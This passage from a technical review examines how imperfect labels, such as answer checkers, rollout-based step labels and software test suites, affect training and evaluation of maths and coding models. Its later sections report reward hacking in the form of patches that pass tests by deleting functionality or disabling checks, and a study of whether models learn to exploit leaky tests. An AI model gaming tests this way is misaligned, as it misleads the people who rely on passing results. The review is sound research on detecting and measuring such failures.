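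*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) supports the general pattern. It found that biased labels harmed fairness more in datasets whose features strongly revealed group membership, and that removing those features could reduce the harm. In two datasets where the features revealed little about group membership, even the most biased labels made no significant difference.

### When an earlier decision shaped the label

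Policing affects which offences enter the record. With many records, somebody's decision also affects whether the outcome happens at all, or whether anyone sees it. Guerdan and colleagues drew a causal diagram of such labels, in which the features influence a decision and the decision can influence both the target and the label. They distinguish five problems:

- Measurement error is a systematic gap between label and target. Managers' reviews stand in for job performance, for example, and a manager may simply favour some employees.
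- The decision itself can change the outcome. If a school tutors the students most likely to fail and most of them pass, a model trained on the results learns that such students were never at risk.
- People see an outcome only for the action taken. Courts learn whether a defendant is re-arrested before trial only if the judge released that defendant.
- Past decisions also selected who is in the data. If judges denied bail more often to some groups, the records contain few outcomes for them, and the model predicts less well for those groups.
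- Confounding arises when the decision depended on something missing from the data. A doctor may treat a patient because of a heart trace that the model never receives, so treated and untreated patients differ in ways the model can't adjust for.

If the decision doesn't affect the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. This is true of a checker that marks finished mathematics solutions, because nothing people do with a solution changes its final answer. Labels from hospital, court or school records can have all five problems at once.

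In a companion paper, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, correct for several of these problems together. Their method predicts what would happen under one particular decision, such as leaving a patient out of a care programme:

1. Train only on people who received that decision, so that the outcomes are the relevant ones.
2. Weight each person by the overall share who received the decision, divided by that person's own chance of receiving it. If half of all patients stayed out but people like this one did so only 20% of the time, the weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which makes up for the similar patients whom the selection removed.
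3. Use Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, with error rates measured for that decision alone.

The third step matters because a decision can change the checker's error rates. Among unenrolled patients in the hospital data, high spending wrongly flagged 37% of those without great need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%, which is consistent with closer medical supervision leading to more bills. An enrolled patient without great need was therefore slightly more likely to get a high-cost label (64%) than an unenrolled patient with great need (61%).

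To find the error rates, the method needs two of three outside facts for each decision: a kind of patient who certainly lacks the condition, a kind who certainly has it, or the condition's true frequency in the population. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 simulated records, in one setting with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%. In that setting, a model with no corrections was 53.0% accurate, and one that accounted for the decision but not the label errors reached 68.2%. The full method reached 73.4% when given the true error rates, close to the 77.1% of a model trained on true outcomes. When it had to estimate the rates, its accuracy fell to 66.0%, below that of the model without label error correction. Across five pairs of error rates, the method with estimated rates beat that model three times and lost twice.

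The method also assumes that, for a given decision, the error rates are the same for everyone. It corrects mismatch that depends on the decision but leaves in place any mismatch that depends on other features.

### Why outcome labels alone cannot show which kind of error they contain

There is a four-step argument that a developer who has unlimited items with outcome labels, but no other information, cannot tell whether the errors are noise or mismatch.

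1. The most that unlimited data can reveal is $P(Y'=1\mid x)$, one number for each kind of item.
2. Three unknown numbers produce it, namely the chance that such an item is good and the two error rates for that kind of item.
3. Many combinations of the three give the same result. The shortcut's 0.8 could mean that every such solution is unsound and the checker accepts 80% of them. It could also mean that 80% are sound and the checker is perfect, or that all are sound and the checker rejects a fifth.
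4. These possibilities produce identical datasets, so no training method, test or sample size can distinguish them.

Im and Grigas (2023) proved this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. In their example, some items are certainly good, some are certainly bad, and some are in between. In one possible world, 56% of the in-between items are good and the checker rejects a tenth of the good ones. In another, 44% are good and the checker accepts a tenth of the bad ones. Half of the in-between items get a positive label in both worlds, but the best verdict on such an item is "good" in the first and "bad" in the second. Because the labels look the same, any rule learned from them must be wrong in one of the worlds. The certainly good and certainly bad items would be enough to reveal the error rates under class-conditional noise, but they don't help here.

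If $\rho$ is an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates for any item, they prove that every method has a worst case in which its error exceeds the best possible by at least $\rho/16$, however many labels it gets. With $\rho = 0.2$ that is only 1.25 percentage points, so the theorem shows that some excess error is unavoidable in the worst case but gives little idea of its typical size. They also prove that the excess error of uncorrected training is at most proportional to $\rho$, so without further assumptions no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. *Label Noise* (2024) derives a similar lower bound. If the labels carry too little information about some share of the items, a two-class detector can only guess on them, and it loses half that share in accuracy.

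Noise is the simpler explanation for label errors, and developers can sometimes test it, but they need outside information about the error rates. If errors are class-conditional and both rates are below one half, no detector can predict them, so on average a detector must disagree with held-out labels at least as often as the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues applied this test to Clothing1M, a set of a million automatically labeled clothing photographs, using error rates measured on a subset with corrected labels. Noise at those rates would have caused disagreement on at least 38% of held-out photographs. Their network disagreed on only 16%, so it had learned to predict many of the errors.

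In the shortcut example, 12% of the labels are wrong. A detector that accepts sound solutions and shortcuts and rejects everything else disagrees with only 4.5% of the labels, which would reveal the mismatch to anyone who knew the true error rate. Disagreement above 12% would be inconclusive, because the wrong labels may be only noise or the detector may be too weak to spot the pattern in them.

Several other kinds of outside information could settle the question:

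- Human judgement of a sample can show whether the errors share a feature. If someone reads 50 of the 595 accepted solutions at random, about ten will be flawed, and eight of those will use the shortcut.
- Several independent labels for each item can reveal the truth behind them. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that a yes-or-no property requires at least three per item, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels, which can come from different language models.
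- Another measurement can help if the cause of the bias does not affect it, which is the basis of *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026). Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that compared speeding tickets with actual speeds estimated from mobile phones, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even where speeding did not.

Independent labels are hard to get. Three programs that compare final answers would all accept the same lucky guesses, and their agreement would make the shortcut look sound. Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

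### Three borderline cases

A flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program, produces noise if it affects all programs equally, but mismatch if its error rate depends on the program's features. Suppose the test is flaky only for programs that run several threads at once, and correct programs of this kind pass 70% of the time. Each result is random, but multi-threading is visible in the code, so the detector learns to score correct multi-threaded programs at 0.7. Running the test repeatedly can still help. If the developer accepts any program that passes at least once in five runs, 99.8% of the correct multi-threaded programs are accepted, though faulty programs also get five chances to pass.

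An ambiguous question has two defensible readings, but the answer key records only one, and label errors cluster on such questions. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) notes a similar pattern in Clothing1M, where ambiguous and poorly described items are more likely to have wrong labels. This is mismatch by definition, but it may be a mild form. If an ambiguous item's label is equally likely to be wrong whether the item is good or bad, and that chance is below one half, then items more likely good than bad still score above 0.5. The ranking of ambiguous items against clear ones can still be wrong, as it was between women and men. But the ranking is preserved if label flips become steadily rarer as items move away from an even chance of being good, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that it is preserved under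 a broad range of feature-dependent errors. If whoever wrote the key always preferred the same reading, however, correct answers under the other reading always fail, and the detector can learn to reject them.

If a checker rejects correct answers in one notation, such as fractions, it produces mismatch for a detector that reads the whole solution, and running the checker again changes nothing. If a program converts each answer to a standard form before the detector receives it, the detector can't see the original notation, and the same wrong labels act as noise unless some other visible feature reveals it. The damage also depends on whether the writer of the solutions can adapt. When Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker reject correct answers in one common format, the models in training stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. A detector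 that scores solutions people have already written keeps marking down every correct answer in the rejected notation, because those solutions can't change.

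## Final answers as labels for mathematical reasoning

Mathematics problems with short answers suit outcome labels because one answer key can grade any number of solutions. Researchers can use the key to label either a whole solution, by whether its final answer is correct, or each step, by whether solutions that continue from it tend to reach the correct answer.

### Labelling a whole solution

Cobbe and colleagues label each solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Because their detector predicts that label after every token, it also learns to score unfinished solutions. Suppose 40 training solutions open with the same two lines and 12 of them reach the right answer. The score for those lines with the lowest squared error is the average label, 0.3. *AutoPSV* (2024) gives the general theorem that the ideal score for a partial solution is its chance of ending in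 the right answer. It also turns such scores into step labels by treating a sharp relative drop from one step to the next as the solution's first error.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which at least 99% of the accepted answers were correct, while the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted just 35% to 58% of correct answers. (These figures concern final answers only, so a lucky guess counts as correct.)

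Many of the errors come from how the checker is configured. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of a set of correctly rewritten answers. The few wrong acceptances can also be systematic. One checker in the audit accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000.

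*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest audit. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, and kept the 226,000 responses that had a clearly marked final answer but that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with only one verdict. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

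The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers, so about 770,000 were outside the rejected set. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of those, the false negative rate was about 87,000/(87,000 + 770,000), or 10%. Cai and colleagues measured a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on a different set of problems.

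A 10% error rate matters because the errors cluster on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce. Xu and colleagues followed two models through reinforcement learning on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts on half of the problems, whereas the language models judged all eight wrong on only 35%. The model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt is marked wrong, so the checker's errors wasted about 15% of the problems at that stage.

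Their fix is a small language model, also called TinyV, that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. Because the recheck can only turn rejections into acceptances, it lowers the false negative rate but can only raise the false positive rate. About 139,000 of the rejected answers in the audit were wrong. A recheck that passed 5% of them would add 7,000 wrong acceptances while recovering up to 87,000 correct answers, so the benefit would outweigh the harm. At the 33.6% false positive rate Cai and colleagues found for a language model used as a checker, it would add 47,000 wrong acceptances. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported, so it is unknown how many wrong acceptances come with the correct answers it recovers.

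A checker's accuracy also seems to matter less for training than for grading. Gupta and Joshi cite another learned checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, yet training with it improved the model by only 0.8 points.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker would accept a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways on the school-level problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected. One version imitated worked solutions written by people, and the other learned from its own solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and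 23.5%.

Human raters then read each version's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions from the version that imitated people and 19.8% of those from the version trained on final answers. But the raters often disagreed. For the version trained on final answers, the rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough, so the gap between the versions is uncertain.

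Uesato and colleagues also trained detectors to choose among the 96 samples, one on final-answer labels and one on human labels for each step. Applied to the version that imitated people, they performed almost equally well:

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Detector trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
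| Detector trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

(Cobbe and colleagues' original system, with a 175-billion-parameter model, got 45% of the answers wrong, so the underlying model matters a great deal.)

The detector trained on final answers removed a surprising amount of flawed reasoning, given that its labels contain no information about individual steps. On a validation set of 913 steps, it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. This may be partly because, if a solution goes wrong in its last line, the outcome label marks all the earlier, sound steps as bad, and no detector reading those steps can foresee the mistake. But Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the last step alone, so this can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model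 than working out the answer, so the detector learns the easier task. They also warn that the result may depend on the subject, because in school arithmetic bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

The detector was also a better reward than the labels it was trained on. When the researchers used it instead of the final-answer check to train a model that had never imitated human solutions, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The size of this improvement is also uncertain because the raters disagreed.

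*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison on harder competition problems and found that a detector trained on step labels did better than one trained on final answers. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, mostly ones that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. A detector built from GPT-4 and trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A detector trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the detector trained on steps scored 72.9%, the one trained on final answers 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%.

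These two detectors trained on different solutions, and final-answer labels have two separate weaknesses: they accept lucky solutions, and they don't show where a mistake is. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues had smaller models learn from identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large detector, which stood in for people
- one label per solution from the same large detector
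- one label per solution from the final answer

The small detectors trained on step labels did best, those trained on the large detector's whole-solution labels came next, and those trained on final answers did worst. The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label reflects the harm done by lucky solutions. The gap between step labels and whole-solution labels from the same large detector reflects the value of knowing where the mistake is. Both gaps were substantial, even though the test itself counted only final answers. Lightman and colleagues think the harm from lucky solutions is unusually large in this set of problems, so they consider the large detector's whole-solution labels the fairer comparison. (They also favour step labels on safety grounds, since these reward reasoning that people endorse.)

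### Labelling each step with rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, computed step labels from the answer key instead. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the sampler, complete the solution several times. They used eight rollouts.
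3. Compare each rollout's final answer with the key.
4. Turn the results into a label. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise, and the soft label is the share of rollouts that are correct.
5. Repeat for every step, and train a detector on the labels.

Suppose the sampler reaches the right answer 30% of the time from a sound step. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, and the hard label then marks the step wrong. Now suppose a different step contains a mistake, but the sampler corrects it or happens to cancel it out 10% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, so the hard label marks the unsound step right about 57% of the time.

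More rollouts don't solve the problem, as the values of Youden's J in the last column show:

| Rollouts | Sound step marked wrong | Unsound step marked right | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 24% | 34% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 6% | 57% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 81% | 0.18 |
| 32 | under 0.01% | 97% | 0.03 |

With these rates, J peaks at five rollouts. As more are added, the hard label approaches 1 for every step from which the sampler can succeed. The soft label works better because it converges to 0.3 for the sound step and 0.1 for the unsound one. But these values are the sampler's chances of success, which depend on the problem as much as on the step. On an easy problem, the sampler might recover from an unsound step 60% of the time, giving that step twice the soft label of the sound step above. On a very hard problem, it might succeed from a sound step only 5% of the time. All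 eight of eight rollouts would then fail 66% of the time, and the step would be labeled wrong.

A rollout label measures the sampler's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. The resulting errors depend on how hard the problem is, which a detector can learn to estimate, so they are a case of proxy mismatch. A correction that assumes fixed error rates can't remove them.

Math-Shepherd's own data show signs of this. Checked against 160 hand-labelled steps from school-level problems, its hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts but less accurate with more, as expected from the table. Larger samplers gave better labels. Removing the test questions from the sampler's training data made the labels for the same steps markedly worse.

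The rollout labels were still useful. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the detector trained on them scored 93.2% on school-level problems and 44.5% on competition problems, compared with 91.8% and 40.4% for one trained on final answers. On competition problems, it also beat a detector trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Math-Shepherd attributes this to having four times as much data and to the human labels covering solutions by GPT-4, which read differently from those of the models it tested.

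### Rollout labels against human labels

Like Lightman's comparison, that test counted only final answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a detector finds the mistake. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from rollouts, from a larger language model acting as a judge, and from people. They tested the resulting detectors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if any. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at passing solutions without errors.

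| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Correct answers when choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote beat all three detectors with 66.2%, but the reversal makes sense because, when only the final answer counts, a detector gains nothing by spotting flawed reasoning behind a right answer and may score worse for it. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. A detector trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the wrong step in about 19 of them, compared with about 174 for one trained on human labels.

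Rollout labels work less well on harder problems, as expected from how they are calculated. On school-level problems, the detector trained on rollouts had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On olympiad problems, it passed only 54% of the fully correct solutions, while the detector trained on human labels passed 86%. Samplers often fail to reach the right answer on hard problems even when they continue from a sound step, so the detector had probably learned to flag sound steps in such solutions as errors.

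Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more successes before labeling a step correct. At the rates in the worked example, requiring two successes in eight would improve J from 0.37 to 0.56. In their experiments, however, every increase in the threshold made the detector worse, probably because real data contain many sound steps with a very low success rate, and a stricter rule rejects more of them.

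How to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole solution is sound. But rollout scores all forecast the same final result. If the forecasts for a solution rise from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the last one gives it a 90% chance of being right, while their product is 0.06. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for detectors trained on rollouts, and that products or minimums worked better for those trained on judge or human labels.

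### Cleaning up step labels

The simplest remedy is to check the labels from rollouts against those from a judge model. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the two agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the solutions survived, and a detector trained on them matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter detector, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels alone. However, this detector does not rely purely on outcome labels, since the judge assesses each step.

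Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, cleaned the labels without a stronger judge. They compared rollout labels with human ones and found two kinds of error. The sampler underrates sound steps on problems it usually fails, and it puts the first error too late when it can repair early mistakes. They therefore divide a step's success rate $c$ by the sampler's success rate $s$ when it starts the problem from scratch:

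$$\hat c = \min(c/s,\ 1)$$

If the sampler solves a problem 30% of the time, a sound step with a 30% success rate gets a corrected label of 1, and an unsound step with a 10% rate gets 0.33. The correction applies only near the predicted error, where the error's location is most doubtful. It helps less with a strong sampler. If the sampler solves a problem 90% of the time and still reaches the correct answer from an unsound step 60% of the time, that step gets 0.67.

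Ding and colleagues also discard problems that the sampler seldom solves. With these measures and a sampler of only 1.5 billion parameters, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1. But the filtering leaves the detector with few step labels on the problems that are hardest for the sampler.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard labels from eight rollouts agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The models that sampled the rollouts ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest was no better than the smallest. Agreement was far below the 86% in Math-Shepherd, which came from easier problems and a much smaller check. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about a fifth of the human labels in that dataset are themselves wrong.

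Xie and colleagues corrected the two directions of error separately. They used a language model to read each successful rollout, and if a later step explicitly revised the step being labelled, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step. This raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. They then trained a detector, replaced every label that differed strongly from its score with the score itself, and trained again. After several rounds, F1 reached 57.4. Such relabelling can remove errors that the detector has not learned, but where the detector has learned a mistaken pattern, its score agrees with the wrong label, so the label stays wrong.

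Rollout labels need no cleaning if the detector is meant to predict the chance of success. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained a detector with two outputs, one for the correctness of the steps so far and one for the chance of a right answer. In their tests, a detector of correctness found more of the early errors and a detector of future success found more of the late ones. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. When they used the sum to decide which partial solutions to continue, the model's accuracy on competition problems was 3.8 points higher than with correctness scores alone.

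### Whether answer labels favour sound reasoning anyway

Sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding answers might improve reasoning by itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let sound reasoning reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of attempts that are sound. The average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, so relative to that average

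$$\text{sound: } (1-p)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{unsound: } -p(\alpha-\beta)$$

Group relative policy optimization divides both by the same standard deviation, so training makes sound reasoning more common on average if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues call this inequality the logic prior, and they also assume large groups containing both right and wrong answers. They acknowledge that the logic prior can fail when a model has learned biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers.

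The theorem also allows one kind of unsound reasoning to spread. Suppose the attempts at one problem have the same proportions as in the shortcut example, where the checker accepts every sound solution, 80% of the shortcuts and 5% of the other flawed solutions. Unsound solutions as a whole succeed 23% of the time, compared with 100% for sound ones, so the logic prior holds by a wide margin. But shortcuts earn an average reward of 0.8, above the overall average of 0.595, so the first updates make both shortcuts and sound reasoning more common. Shortcuts start to become less common only when the overall average passes 0.8.

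Wen and colleagues tested the theory by training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and having a smaller model judge its reasoning. Sound reasoning became more common among right answers from early in training. After 400 steps, however, the model answered most of the training problems correctly nearly every time, and the median share of those right answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. Unsound attempts also succeed almost every time by then, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal and training on final answers no longer favours sound reasoning. The 0.7 figure depends on the judge model's accuracy, since people checked only some of its verdicts.

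A separate question is how much information a detector loses when it gets one label per solution instead of one per step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the loss is limited. Their method finds step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. For solutions of $H$ steps and $n$ labelled examples, the error in predicting a model's average reward is at most of order

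$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ measures coverage, the largest factor by which the model's chance of taking any given step exceeds that step's frequency in the data. $C$ is defined over single steps, and the corresponding number for whole solutions can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

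This result is compatible with the advantage that Lightman's team found for step labels. The bound allows the number of examples to grow with the cube of the solution's length, so outcome labels can still be much less efficient when examples are limited. The theorem also assumes that each total is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure soundness, a solution with two cancelling mistakes breaks the assumption, because its correct final answer earns full marks. The theorem therefore addresses the lack of step-level detail in outcome labels, but not the problem of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

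Jia and colleagues also prove that the best reward for a step is the change it makes to the sampler's chance of success. They prove that training can produce a worse model if the reward is instead the chance of success after the step, which is what a rollout label estimates. For example, a step that raises the chance from 5% to 10% should earn more than one that lowers it from 95% to 90%, but a soft rollout label gives the first step 0.1 and the second 0.9.

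## Tests and proof checkers as labels for programs and proofs

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. To label a program, the checker runs a suite of tests and marks the program good if it passes them all. Take this attempt at a function that reports whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right result for 2024, 2023 and 2000, so a suite of those three tests labels it good. But it is wrong for 1900, 2100 and every other century year that isn't divisible by 400. Those are 3 years in every 400, so a suite of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the bug 47% of the time.

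Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, while tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. Tests examine what a program does rather than how it looks, but only on a few inputs, so a program can pass and still be wrong on the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%.

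### Passing patches and correct patches

Researchers in automatic program repair ran into this problem long before language models wrote code. Systems such as GenProg made many small changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version, and kept any that passed. Researchers call a patch (a change to a program) plausible if it passes the tests, and correct only if it fixes the fault.

GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 faults. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 of those 55. Some of the tests checked only that the program exited without an error code, so for 37 of the 55 faults, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the test suite's own inputs.

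Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test checks its result, removing the feature makes every test pass. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 faults, one more than GenProg. When they reran GenProg with stronger tests on the faults it had patched wrongly, it found no patches.

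*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that only 12 of 181 plausible patches (about 7%) from GenProg and two similar systems were correct. These systems searched huge numbers of candidates, very few of which were correct. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is correct and the tests wrongly accept 0.1% of the others, about ten wrong patches pass for every correct one.

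Language models produce correct patches far more often, but the same arithmetic applies to hard problems. If 5% of the attempts at a problem are correct and the tests accept 10% of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the passing attempts are wrong. If 80% of the attempts are correct and the tests are equally reliable, only about 2% of the passing attempts are wrong. A positive label is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness on a hard problem than on an easy one, even when the checker's error rates are identical.

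### Training on leaky tests

MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the two suites to measure how much training on weak tests harms a model. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and success criteria before collecting the data.

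Zhang trained two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests instead, then used the extra tests to evaluate both on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

During training, 58.8% of attempts earned a reward under the original tests and 50.4% under the extra tests, so the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the version trained on the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the whole interval is below that limit.

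That margin was generous, however, because training raised scores on the held-out tasks by only about 2 points, and a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain. The upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out serious harm to this model, but weak tests may still have made its training noticeably less effective.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Some of these were correct, because the extra tests had faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failing programs under written rules and classified 48% as wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%), which is about 7% of all rewarded programs. An earlier version of the rules had put the figure at 69%, before Zhang identified more of the faults in the extra tests. Treating the extra tests as ground truth would therefore overstate the original tests'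 errors.

The damage was small partly because the false positives were concentrated in fewer than a third of the tasks, where they made up 46% of rewarded programs, compared with 2% in the others. A wrong program that passes also gets the same reward as a correct one, so training favours wrong programs over correct ones only when the group contains no correct program. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive.

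The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong program, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and later ran both for 800 steps, again without finding growth. But for one of them, the check for growth would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time. The model seems to have kept making its old mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. A larger model or longer programs could give a different result, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale.

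Training on the original suite may also do some harm that the average doesn't show. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the model trained on the original suite did 1.6 points worse than the one trained on the extra tests. This is weak evidence, because in one of the other two models the difference was reversed, at 1.4 points.

### Errors in tests for real software

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, labels patches by running only the test files that developers wrote or changed when they fixed each issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took passing patches from three coding tools and ran each project's full set of tests on them. 7.8% of the patches failed.

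They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from that fix. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they read 77 of these patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

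One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that rejected valid points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in the mode where the error occurred. The library then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, and no test in the suite used such a point.

A deliberate search finds many more gaps in test suites. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker, allowed repeated tries, looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures how many test suites can be fooled, rather than how often ordinary attempts pass with a wrong patch. Having a language model write better tests doesn't reliably fix the problem, since 61.9% of the model-written repair tests in that study were defective and rejected the developers' own fix.

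Tests for real software also reject many correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the issue didn't mention. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.

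OpenAI selected these tasks because a model often failed them, so the audit is better suited to finding tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones. The 82 flawed tasks it found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while a separate review led by AI agents found 27.4% broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Most of the other problems make good patches fail. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, the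 broken tasks it passed must make up at least about 8% of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14% by the engineers'.

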